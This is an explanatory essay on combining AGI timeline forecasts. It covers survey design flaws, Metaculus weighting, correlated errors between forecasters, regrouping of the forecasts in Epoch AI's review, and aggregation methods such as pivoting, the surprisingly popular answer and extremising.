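Summaries can make the effect look less strange than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap, but describes HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. That is much easier than doing every task, so a reader would expect it to come well before full automation.

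### Forecasting what other panelists will say

In its first LEAP report, from 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for what had happened.

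titotal, a writer on the EA Forum, argued that these questions have different answers. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. That is the best answer if the institute scores squared errors, as it does. If it scored absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel said that he had misread the question. If many others made the same slip, it is a common error in the published figure.

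The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Its team defended the design, arguing that votes can be counted but nobody can objectively score an opinion about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, a member of the team, added that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own view from what the panel will say. He also said that the problem did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood, but did not accept that one question could separate the two views. A panelist who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may expect the panel to vote at random.

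Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario had household robots loading dishwashers by 2030, which might lead everyone to expect more progress. A member of the team replied that a world with less progress would still match the slow scenario best, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

LEAP's AGI dates resemble the disputed question in that they are forecasts of the year when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. If the panel misjudges how quickly experts will accept that AGI exists, all its dates will be off in the same direction, even if its view of the technology is right.

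### When everyone revises together

The HLMI median moved from 2060 to 2047 during what AI Impacts called an "eventful fourteen months" between two surveys with mostly identical questions. The occupations median also moved earlier. Different people answered the two questions, yet the remaining wait shrank by about 35% in both cases, so something evidently influenced both groups at once.

That could have been shared news, shared error or both, depending on when HLMI arrives.

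| If HLMI arrives in | Error of the 2022 median | Error of the 2023 median | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 25 years too late | 12 years too late | Removed about half of a shared error |
| 2047 | 13 years too late | None | Removed all of it |
| 2055 | 5 years too late | 8 years too early | Overshot |
| 2070 | 10 years too early | 23 years too early | Made a shared error worse |

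ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. It was real evidence about AI, but researchers may also have overreacted to it together, because a fluent chatbot impresses people more than an equally important technical result. Either way, the two medians differ by 13 years, so at least one of them is off by at least six and a half years.

AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023, so part of the shift between the two surveys may reflect the different mix of researchers rather than changed opinions.

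LEAP avoids this problem by surveying the same people again. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ten-point scale for ranking technologies from minor to epochal. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Fifteen percent of the participants raised their estimates by more than a point, but 11% lowered theirs by as much. Most of the large changes therefore offset one another, and the shared movement was small. At least about AI's impact, these people were not simply drawing the same conclusion from the same news.

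Their short-run forecasts were more alike. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. Another half hour of progress in the remaining seven months would leave all three medians too low.

### How Metaculus computes its median

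A Metaculus user answers a date question with a probability distribution. The site combines these distributions, giving newer ones more weight, and publishes the date at which the combined probability reaches 50%. Metaculus says the method should respond to big changes in opinion without being very sensitive to outliers.

In the formula that Metaculus has used, the *n*th forecast, counting from oldest to newest, has a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. If all 1,900 forecasts on the general AI question still stand, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight. When a user revises a forecast, it becomes the newest.

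For a weighted average of independent, equally accurate forecasts, the effective number is (Σ*wᵢ*)² / Σ*wᵢ*², where *wᵢ* is the weight on forecast *i*. With the community median's weights, which favor recent forecasts, 1,900 forecasts are equivalent to about 170 equally weighted ones, before accounting for correlation. This reduction is reasonable because the weighting keeps the median up to date, and a forecast entered in 2020 and never revisited probably contains little information now.

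The weighting formula also affects how to interpret changes in the median. In December 2024, Metaculus's general AI question had 1,437 forecasters and a median of January 2032. By February 2025, it had 62 more forecasters and a median of April 2030, 21 months earlier. By August, the median had moved later again, to July 2032. Under the formula, 62 new forecasts would have carried more than half the total weight in February. The median could therefore have moved 21 months even if most of the 1,437 earlier forecasters hadn't changed their forecasts.

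On the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median moved from May 2027 in July 2025 to August 2028 a year later. AI researchers' predicted dates had been getting earlier in surveys up to 2024, so Metaculus users are not just repeating the researchers' trend.

### What forecasters see before they answer

Metaculus hides the community median for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor the later ones. For the general AI question, the median was probably hidden for only about two days. The question opened on 23 August 2020, and the site lists 25 August as its "spot scoring" time, which is normally when the median becomes visible, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

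Nearly everyone who has forecast since then could have seen the median first. A copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows the current estimate above the prediction button, along with a link to 650 comments. The median is visible unless users hide it in their settings. Metaculus also encourages users to explain their reasoning in the comments and learn from one another, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* describes.

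Showing forecasters the median can reduce the effective number of forecasts without making the crowd less accurate. In the invented crowd described earlier, the common error is typically five years and the individual errors are typically ten. If everyone moves halfway towards the crowd's average, the individual errors halve and the average stays where it was. The error correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the effective number falls from five to two. It falls because each forecaster is now more accurate, so fewer independent forecasters of that quality are needed to match the crowd.

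The narrower spread does harm when people read it as extra certainty. A visible median can also preserve an old error, because when a newcomer copies the displayed date, the copy counts as a new forecast.

AI Impacts' respondents don't see a running median, and in 2016 they seem to have known little about one another's views. Their dates varied widely, but more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. Respondents could look up earlier answers, though, because AI Impacts' invitations link to its previous surveys.

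### What 1,900 forecasts might be worth

Metaculus says its crowd is accurate because individual biases generally balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". The effective-number formula shows how much the crowd's accuracy depends on that condition. Nobody has measured the error correlation for AGI dates, so the rows below are scenarios. The last column assumes that a single forecaster is typically off by ten years.

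| Assumed ρ | Effective number, equal weights | Effective number, Metaculus's weights | Typical error of the weighted average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 170 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 18 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Recency weighting makes a large difference if errors are independent but very little if they are correlated. Most correlations measured on resolved questions were at least 0.3, so the bottom row is the most plausible of the four, though the correlation for AGI forecasts may be higher or lower.

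At an error correlation of 0.1, LEAP's 264 returning participants would be worth 9.7 independent forecasters, and 1,900 equally weighted Metaculus users would be worth only slightly more, at 9.95.

### What a larger sample does buy

More respondents give a better estimate of what the group believes. Going from 352 researchers in 2016 to 2,778 in 2023 cut the sampling error of an average by a factor of about 2.8, assuming opinions were equally spread out in both years. Large samples also allow comparisons between question wordings and between groups of respondents. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. A survey of 30 people could easily have missed that difference or produced one by chance.

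A larger sample doesn't make the group more representative if the same kinds of people decline to answer. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The survey team thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner, so the published date would have been slightly later than the profession as a whole expected.

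Other selection effects may work the opposite way. People who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it, and 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus's forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. Inviting more people from the same pool would make the estimate more precise but would not remove these biases.

AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Grace doesn't claim that the surveys predict AGI well either. The surveys are more reliable as evidence of what researchers think, for instance when somebody claims that nobody in the field is worried.

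### Counting the same people twice

Averaging several aggregate forecasts helps only to the extent that they draw on different people and sources, which they often don't.

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* is a dashboard of 125 forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Fourteen of the entries give the chance of AGI before a particular year, from 27% before 2028 to 84% before 2046, and are better read as points on one curve than as fourteen separate forecasts. If an analyst averaged a Metaculus median with a dashboard figure that weighted Metaculus and Manifold equally, Metaculus would get three-quarters of the weight.

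Manifold isn't fully independent of Metaculus either. One of its markets is labeled a mirror of the Metaculus question on general AI and uses the same resolution criteria. Its traders can look up the Metaculus median before they bet, and some may have contributed forecasts to it. The market also displays an expected year, about 2036 in one copy, while Metaculus displays a median. Very late dates affect an expected year more than a median, so the gap between the sites could arise even if their users had the same beliefs.

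Shared definitions cause a subtler overlap. The 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters, who gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, used Metaculus's definition. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict because it requires robotics, and too loose because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas. If forecasters misjudge how hard the robotics part is, the error will affect both the superforecasters' dates and Metaculus's.

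Even platforms with no users in common can add less information than their size suggests. Suppose errors correlate at 0.3 between two people on the same platform and at 0.2 between people on different ones. Each large platform is then equivalent to 3.3 independent forecasters. Averaging two such platforms raises this only to 4, rather than doubling it to 6.7, because the errors of the platforms' aggregates correlate at 0.67, far more strongly than those of any two individual users.

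## How can an analyst reweight forecasts that share a source?

An analyst who combines published forecasts usually has a list of dates or probabilities and a rough idea of where each one came from. That isn't enough to measure error correlations, but it is enough to stop one source from counting several times. The procedure has five steps:

1. List each forecast's inputs, including the models, datasets, definitions and people it relies on. For each input, ask which forecasts would change if it turned out to be wrong.
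2. Group the forecasts that would change together.
3. Divide the weight among the groups first, and only then among the members of each group.
4. Choose low, middle and high values for the error correlation within groups and between groups.
5. Compute the effective number for each pair of values, and widen the interval around the aggregate to allow for common error.

### Epoch AI's review

*Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023) announced Epoch AI's review of ten forecasts on a forum, where a commenter called Lizka wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. Readers can test this themselves because Epoch AI published the weights that eight of its staff gave each forecast. The staff rated model-based forecasts on whether their assumptions and methods were essentially accurate, and judgement-based forecasts on whether the forecaster was likely to be well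 calibrated.

Biological anchors received half the weight among the five models. Cotra and Karnofsky both relied on that model but appear as separate entries among the five judgements, so it is natural to group them. Metaculus and Samotsvety could form a second group, since Samotsvety's members qualified partly through their results on Metaculus. The AI Impacts survey would be in a group by itself.

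| Forecast | AGI or TAI by 2050 | Epoch AI's weight | Equal weight | Grouped weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 40% | 8% | 20% | 33% |
| Metaculus | 63% | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| Cotra | 60% | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 12% | 20% | 17% |
| Aggregate | | 57% | 53% | 51% |

The aggregates follow Epoch AI's rule for judgements, the weighted geometric mean of odds. If *pᵢ* is a forecast and *wᵢ* its weight, the logarithm of the combined odds is

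Σ *wᵢ* ln[*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)].

Grouping also lowers the probability for 2030 from 24% to 19%, and for 2100 from 88% to 84%. The median moves from 2045 to just before 2050.

Of the six-point drop from 57% to 51%, four points come from discarding the staff's ratings and two from grouping overlapping forecasts. An analyst who trusts the ratings can keep them by giving each group the average rating of its members, which produces 56%. Weighting the groups equally gives the survey a third of the weight, even though the staff trusted it least.

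### How much precision is left?

If errors correlate at 0.7 within groups and 0.3 between them, the five forecasts are equivalent to 2.0 independent ones. Both correlations are assumptions, so the table includes results for other values. The last column gives an estimate of the aggregate's typical error, meaning its gap from the probability that the best available evidence would support. This estimate is calculated from the spread of the five forecasts, using the earlier formula for the error variance of an average.

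| Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Effective number | Typical error of the 51% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 15 |

The top row gives 4.5 instead of 5 because the grouped weights are unequal. The bottom row may be more accurate than it looks, because three of the five entries are aggregates, and the errors of aggregates correlate more strongly than those of individual forecasters.

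Replacing the correlations in the top row with those in the bottom row triples the typical error, while the whole reweighting moves the centre by six points. So for these five forecasts, the correction affects the claimed precision more than the centre. Other defensible groupings give similar results.

| Groups | AGI or TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Cotra and Karnofsky together, the rest separate | 54% |
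| Cotra, Karnofsky and Samotsvety together, the rest separate | 53% |
| Metaculus and Samotsvety together, the rest separate | 51% |
| Everyone except the survey together | 48% |

Even the last grouping has some justification, because Epoch AI thinks most of the judgements probably extrapolate from recent machine-learning progress and trends in research inputs. But any set of positive weights would have kept the aggregate between 40% and 63%, the lowest and highest of the five forecasts.

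The widened error applies to the 51%, not to the range of possible dates. Epoch AI's combined distribution runs from 2025 at its 10th percentile to 2107 at its 90th, which is about as wide as Samotsvety's own distribution. Averaging whole distributions this way doesn't narrow the result as more forecasters are added, so it creates no false precision to correct, though the individual distributions may still be too narrow. An analyst who has only single dates needs to widen their spread, for instance with the correction factor from *Assessing Uncertainty from Point Forecasts*.

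### When the centre does move

The five models' forecasts vary far more than the judgements do. Their probabilities for 2050 range from 8% to 47%, and biological anchors gives the highest. Individual staff members gave biological anchors weights ranging from 14% to 83%. Depending on whose weights are used, the combined probability is anywhere from about 16% to 41% for the models, compared with 54% to 59% for the judgements.

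With equal weights, the five models average 20%. If four more analysts published versions of Cotra's model that also gave 47%, the average would rise to 32% without any new evidence. Grouping these four versions with Cotra's original and giving the group the weight of one model would keep the average at 20%.

Another commenter on Sevilla's post, Vasco Grilo, noted that the models' combined median was 2089 and the judgements' was 2045, and asked how much weight each type should get. Averaging the two types equally would count biological anchors in both. The biological anchors model would have 25% of the total weight, Cotra's forecast 8.5% and Karnofsky's 6%, so about 40% would go to forecasts that rely at least partly on one report. The staff's ratings don't prevent this, since according to Epoch AI, those who gave more weight to the model tended to give more to Cotra's personal forecast too.

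An analyst who lists the forecasts' inputs may also find that some forecasts describe separate routes to the same outcome. One of the five models forecasts when engineers could simulate an entire human brain. Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities, treating the models as rival accounts of how AI will develop and each model's weight as the chance that its assumptions are right. The commenter Daniel_Eth objected that brain simulation is an additional route. If it had a 25% chance of success by 2050 and ordinary machine learning had an independent 47% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 60%, well above either. Sevilla replied that many of the other models already include brain simulation implicitly, in which case adding it separately would count it twice.

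### Weights from a covariance matrix

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* offers a formal alternative to grouping. It treats the sources' errors as jointly normal and derives the combined distribution from their covariance matrix **Σ**, which holds the variance of each source's error and the covariance of each pair. The weights that minimize the error variance are

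**w** = **Σ**⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace these weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on pairs of forecasts, which Newbold and Granger extended to larger sets in 1974. For two forecasts, the weight on the first is

(σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the error variances and σ₁₂ is the covariance. A forecast gets less weight if its errors are large or if they covary strongly with everyone else's.

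With equally accurate forecasters and the middle correlations of 0.7 and 0.3, the formula gives the survey 28% of the weight and each of the other four forecasts 18%. The aggregate is 52%, halfway between the equal-weight and grouped answers. The formula would give each group a third of the weight if members of a group shared all their error, and each forecast a fifth if they shared no more error with each other than with outsiders. Grouped and equal weights are therefore the two extremes, and any correlation in between gives an aggregate from 51% to 53%.

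*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* finds the combined distribution "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". In this example, nearly all the sensitivity is in the distribution's width. Raising the correlations from the low values to the high ones moves the optimal aggregate by only one point but more than doubles the typical error.

### Counting the evidence instead

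*Combining Overlapping Information* starts from the evidence behind the opinions. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) develop the same idea in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* with an example of two colleagues deciding whether to hire a television developer. Ahmed knows eight of the developer's shows, six of which succeeded, and Beatrice also knows eight, two of which succeeded. Both start from a uniform prior, which is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure, so Ahmed puts the chance that the next show succeeds at 7/10 and Beatrice puts it at 3/10.

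The average is 50%, but it counts two failures twice because they are on both lists. Together, the lists contain 14 different shows, eight of them successes, so the combined estimate is (8 + 1)/(14 + 2), or 56%.

Overlap can shift the centre of the combined forecast as well as reduce its precision, depending on which way the shared evidence points. Suppose that two forecasters each have ten equally strong pieces of evidence, six of which favour AGI by 2050, and that they share five. Leaving priors aside, both say 60%. If three of the shared pieces favour AGI by 2050, then nine of the 15 distinct pieces do, and the combined forecast is still 60%, though it rests on 15 pieces instead of 20. If all five shared pieces favour it, only seven of the 15 do, and the combined forecast falls to 47%.

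When forecasters have separate evidence, their combined probability can justifiably be more extreme than any of their individual forecasts. Babic and colleagues give the example of three executives, from marketing, finance and operations, who each see a 97% chance that their company will break even. If their reasons are largely independent, the group should be more than 97% confident, but averaging their forecasts would give only 97%. AI timeline forecasters who had all read the same report would have much less reason to adopt a probability more extreme than their average.

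An analyst who doesn't know how much two forecasts overlap can still use the method to bound the combined probability. If two people have equal amounts of evidence and give probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *p*₁ the smaller, the combined probability must lie between *p*₂/(2 − *p*₁) and (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(1 + *p*₂). For Karnofsky's 44% and Cotra's 60%, the range is 38% to 65%. The limits apply when the pair share as much of the evidence as possible on one side and none on the other. Here the analyst also knows that the main shared source, biological anchors, gives 47% by 2050. That is close enough to both forecasts that counting it twice probably didn't distort their average much.

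The arithmetic also assumes that evidence comes in pieces that can be counted separately, like draws from an urn. A report on AI timelines is more like one large piece of evidence, and people disagree about how much weight to give it.

### How climate scientists treat related models

Climate scientists have faced the same problem for longer. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that research groups borrow one another's ideas, data and computer code, so models with different names can be near-duplicates. The collections of models that scientists average contain whatever each institution could contribute, much as a list of AI forecasts contains whatever people chose to publish.

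Scientists can identify related climate models by their ancestry. In 2018 Boé counted how many major components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) pairs of models had in common. Sharing even one component made their results measurably closer. But modelling groups don't always publish their code or their models' histories, so Boé had to use version numbers to decide whether two components were the same. Institutions number their versions differently, which makes this method less reliable.

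Scientists can also compare the models' output. In 2011, Masson and Knutti grouped models by their simulated temperature and rainfall, and the resulting family tree closely matched what was known about shared components. However, two models can produce similar output through different mechanisms, or because both are close to the truth. Abramowitz and colleagues describe two models that look like duplicates until one plots the observations, which lie between them, so penalizing the pair for similarity would penalize accuracy.

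For AI timelines, shared sources are a better guide to whether forecasts are independent than similar outputs are. A climate model produces values for many places and seasons, whereas a timeline forecast may be a single date, and two people can easily arrive at 2040 for unrelated reasons. Forecasters also often say which reports they used. Comparing outputs becomes more useful when forecasters publish intermediate estimates, such as future spending on training runs, because several of those are less likely to match by chance.

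### Do corrected weights predict better?

Soule (2019), in *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations*, tested a simplified version of covariance weighting on economic forecasts from 15 countries. He estimated each expert's accuracy from past quarters, assumed a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of experts, and tested the resulting weights on later forecasts. With eight quarters of history, the method beat the simple average on 65% of the 68 data series, but on only 54% of the 1,733 individual forecasts. Its median advantage in error was about a quarter of a percentage point. A journal version, *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, also reports that the method outperforms the alternatives when records are short.

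In Soule's simulations with three experts and eight past forecasts, assuming a correlation worked better than estimating one. Weights based on an assumed correlation of 0.3 gave 23.8% less error than a typical expert, compared with 16.7% for the simple average and 14.6% for weights based on the estimated average correlation.

The value of 0.3 was far below most correlations in the economic data, which were often above 0.8. The lower value worked because a high correlation makes the weights very sensitive to small differences in measured accuracy, many of which are due to luck. An analyst might therefore use a low correlation to set the weights and a realistic one to set the width of the interval.

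These results don't show that grouping would improve an AGI forecast. Soule's method uses one correlation for everyone, so its advantage comes from giving better forecasters more weight. If all the forecasters had equally good records, or no records, the method would reduce to the simple average. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a result that is more relevant to dependence. Herger and co-authors found that choosing climate models for performance alone, without regard to how closely related they were, could produce a worse average than choosing them at random.

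Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, tested a different approach on 85 people's answers to 180 questions. Their model includes each question's difficulty as well as each person's skill, to account for people's tendency to do badly on the same questions. It was more accurate than models that assumed independence, which treated every agreeing answer as fresh evidence and were overconfident. A simple average doesn't count agreement as extra evidence, so it has less overconfidence to correct.

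### When equal weights are the better choice

Economists call the success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle. In theory, weights that account for accuracy and correlation should forecast better than equal weights, but Wang and colleagues report that simple combinations remain hard to beat after more than fifty years of research. In the M4 forecasting competition, a simple combination came third on the yearly data.

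The usual explanation is estimation error. Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that estimated weights can be further from the true optimum than equal weights are, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle (2015)*. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle (2023)* points out that if equal weights happen to be optimal, estimating them can only add noise. Elliott calculated in 2011 that the greatest possible advantage of perfect weights over equal weights is often small enough for estimation error to cancel it.

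This objection rules out estimating a covariance matrix for AGI forecasts. Five forecasts require five variances and ten covariances, and there are no outcomes to estimate them from. Grouping avoids estimation, but it replaces statistical noise with the analyst's judgement. An analyst could defend reporting a probability of 48% for 2050, by putting everyone except the survey in one group, or 54%, by grouping only Cotra with Karnofsky, and so could pick whichever grouping gave the answer they wanted. Analysts can limit this freedom by choosing the groups before calculating anything and publishing the result for every grouping they considered plausible.

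Grouping is worthwhile when the list contains near-duplicates, one family of forecasts is much larger than the others, and that family disagrees with the rest. If no family is much larger, grouping barely changes the weights, and if the large family agrees with the rest, changing the weights barely changes the answer. An analyst who can't trace the forecasts' inputs can only guess at the groups. In all these cases, equal weights with a wider interval are the better choice.

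Gaba also recommends this combination for business forecasts. Earlier research found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. Gaba and his colleagues tested the combination on the problem of a newspaper seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. Allowing for correlation between the demand forecasts changed how much the seller ordered and raised expected profit, in some cases by more than 20%.

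## Can extra questions to forecasters recover what they do not share?

An analyst who groups forecasts by source has to infer what each forecaster relied on. The forecasters know more about this than the analyst, and survey designers can use that knowledge by asking them to predict one another's answers.

### Why a plain average overweights shared evidence

In the earlier example, each expert averages ten equally reliable pieces of evidence, six that every expert has seen and four that only that expert has seen. The shared pieces get 60% of the weight in every forecast, so they also get 60% in the average, however many experts there are. But ten experts have 46 different pieces of evidence between them, and someone who could see them all would give the six shared ones only 13% of the weight. With a thousand experts, the shared pieces should get under 0.2%.

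Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, puts this into an equation. Let *s* be the date that the shared evidence points to, *tᵢ* the date that forecaster *i*'s private evidence points to, and *w* the weight that each forecaster gives to private evidence. Forecaster *i* then answers

*fᵢ* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *w tᵢ*.

If private evidence is right on average, the average of the *tᵢ* approaches the true date *T* as the crowd grows. The mean forecast *f̄* therefore approaches (1 − *w*)*s* + *wT*, which is wrong unless the shared evidence is exactly right.

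### Pivoting

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each forecaster for their own best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. Their method, called pivoting, uses the difference between the two.

When a forecaster predicts somebody else's answer, she knows the shared evidence but has to guess what the other person's private evidence suggests. Her best guess is her own forecast, because that is where she expects any new evidence to point. If she also knows *w*, her prediction of the others is

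*gᵢ* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *w fᵢ*.

Averaging over the crowd gives *ḡ* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *w f̄*. Subtracting this from the equation for *f̄* removes *s* and leaves *f̄* − *ḡ* = *w*(*T* − *f̄*), so

*T* = *f̄* + (*f̄* − *ḡ*)/*w*.

Suppose forecasters' mean date for AGI is 2036, but on average they expect others to say 2039. This suggests that their private evidence points to an earlier date than the shared evidence does. The true date should then be earlier than 2036, but how much earlier depends on *w*, which the analyst doesn't know.

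| Weight on shared evidence (1 − *w*) | Date the shared evidence points to | Pivoted date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2066 | 2033 |
| 25% | 2048 | 2032 |
| 50% | 2042 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2040 | 2024 |

Since 2024 has passed, a gap of three years is incompatible with the last row, unless one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" avoids estimating *w* by setting it to 1, its highest possible value. This makes the correction as small as the formula allows and gives a forecast of 2*f̄* − *ḡ*, or 2033 in the example. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) doubles the correction, which gives 3*f̄* − 2*ḡ*, or 2030.

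Moving the mean by *k* times the gap leaves a fraction 1 − *kw* of its original error. Because *w* lies between 0 and 1, the error can't grow if *k* is at most 2, and Rilling proves that no larger multiple guarantees this. If only some forecasters have private evidence, *w* is multiplied by their share of the crowd. When *w* is 0.5, the minimal pivot removes half the error and Rilling's neutral pivot removes all of it. When *w* is 0.1, they remove only 10% and 20%. Both corrections are therefore weakest in crowds that rely most on the same sources.

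Pivoting uses means, so it fails if even one forecaster asked for a year answers "never". Asking for the probability of AGI by a given year avoids this problem. If forecasters' average probability of AGI by 2035 is 40%, and they expect others to average 30%, the minimal pivot is 50% and the neutral pivot is 60%.

### How well pivoting has worked

Rilling compared the methods on twelve sets of experimental data, including Palley and Soll's own studies of coins and grocery prices. In the coin studies, participants saw some flips of a biased coin and estimated how often it would land heads. The table shows how much lower the typical (root mean squared) error was with each pivot than with the plain average.

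| Task | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Coins: everyone also sees private flips | 29% | 30% |
| Coins: only some people see private flips | 16% | 27% |
| Coins: some people all see the same extra flips | 8% | 8% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
| Trivia, at five levels of difficulty | 4–14% | 8–25% |
| Winners of basketball games | 1–2% | 1–3% |

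The neutral pivot beat the plain average in all twelve datasets, though the difference could easily be due to chance in two of them. It did poorly in groups of about five people, where one odd answer can distort the gap.

The third row may be the closest to AI timelines, because the better-informed members of the crowd all have the same extra information, as insiders who had read the same unpublished results would. Pivoting is based on a model in which their private evidence is separate, and the gains were small when they shared it.

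Rilling also used the right answers to calculate which multiple of the gap would have worked best in each dataset. The best multiple ranged from 1.5 to 7.8. Applied to the three-year gap in the example, those multiples would put AGI anywhere from about 2013 to about 2032, so the direction of the correction is easier to defend than its size.

Peker's alternative always returns a date that one of the forecasters gave. It calculates what share of the predictions about others' forecasts are later than the mean forecast. If 30% are, it returns the date that 30% of the forecasts are later than. In Rilling's comparison, Peker's method was the most accurate in the four datasets where the neutral pivot wasn't.

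### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) apply a similar idea to votes in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. Those who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Suppose also that everyone knows these percentages, starts with even odds, and then treats their own inclination as evidence.

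A yes voter thinks Philadelphia has a 60% chance of being the capital, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. A no voter puts the chance at 20% and predicts 66%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% of people say yes, while the average prediction across all voters is 73%. "Yes" is less popular than predicted, so the rule correctly picks "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes and the average prediction would be 77%, so the rule would pick "yes". A majority vote would give "yes" in both cases.

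Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions for which ideal reasoners would give the same votes with the same confidence, although the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. Their responses to the two questions would differ only in how they predicted other people would vote.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Most people predicted a nearly even split on the general knowledge questions, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority.

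Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to put 20th-century works into price categories. Professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and each of them takes this into account when judging a piece. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect accepted a high price once about 25% of the panel voted for it. Timeline forecasters may also share a starting point, such as the knowledge that many past predictions of AGI were too early, and a majority vote would count that shared information once for each forecaster.

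The rule would be harder to apply to "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" People have a rough sense of how many others know their state capitals, but nobody has seen how experts vote when AGI is nine years away. Forecasters' predictions of the vote might therefore be weak evidence of whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

### Extremising

Extremising needs no extra question. It pushes a pooled probability away from the middle, on the grounds that a group knows more than its typical member. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

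*p*ᵃ / [*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ],

which raises the odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 2.5, a pooled forecast of 60% becomes 73%.

The average of several probability forecasts can be too close to 50% for two reasons. First, a forecaster whose best estimate is 99% can err downwards by a lot but upwards by only one point, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Using the median avoids this. Second, people who know they are missing evidence give less extreme probabilities, which affects the median too. If many people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

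Baron and colleagues tested the formula on a geopolitical forecasting tournament with nearly 2,000 participants. The best value of *a* was 2.43 for the average of self-described experts and 3.08 for the average of everyone else. Extremising cut the squared error of the experts' average from 0.187 to 0.148 and the non-experts' from 0.196 to 0.139. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose *a* using the same outcomes they scored it on.

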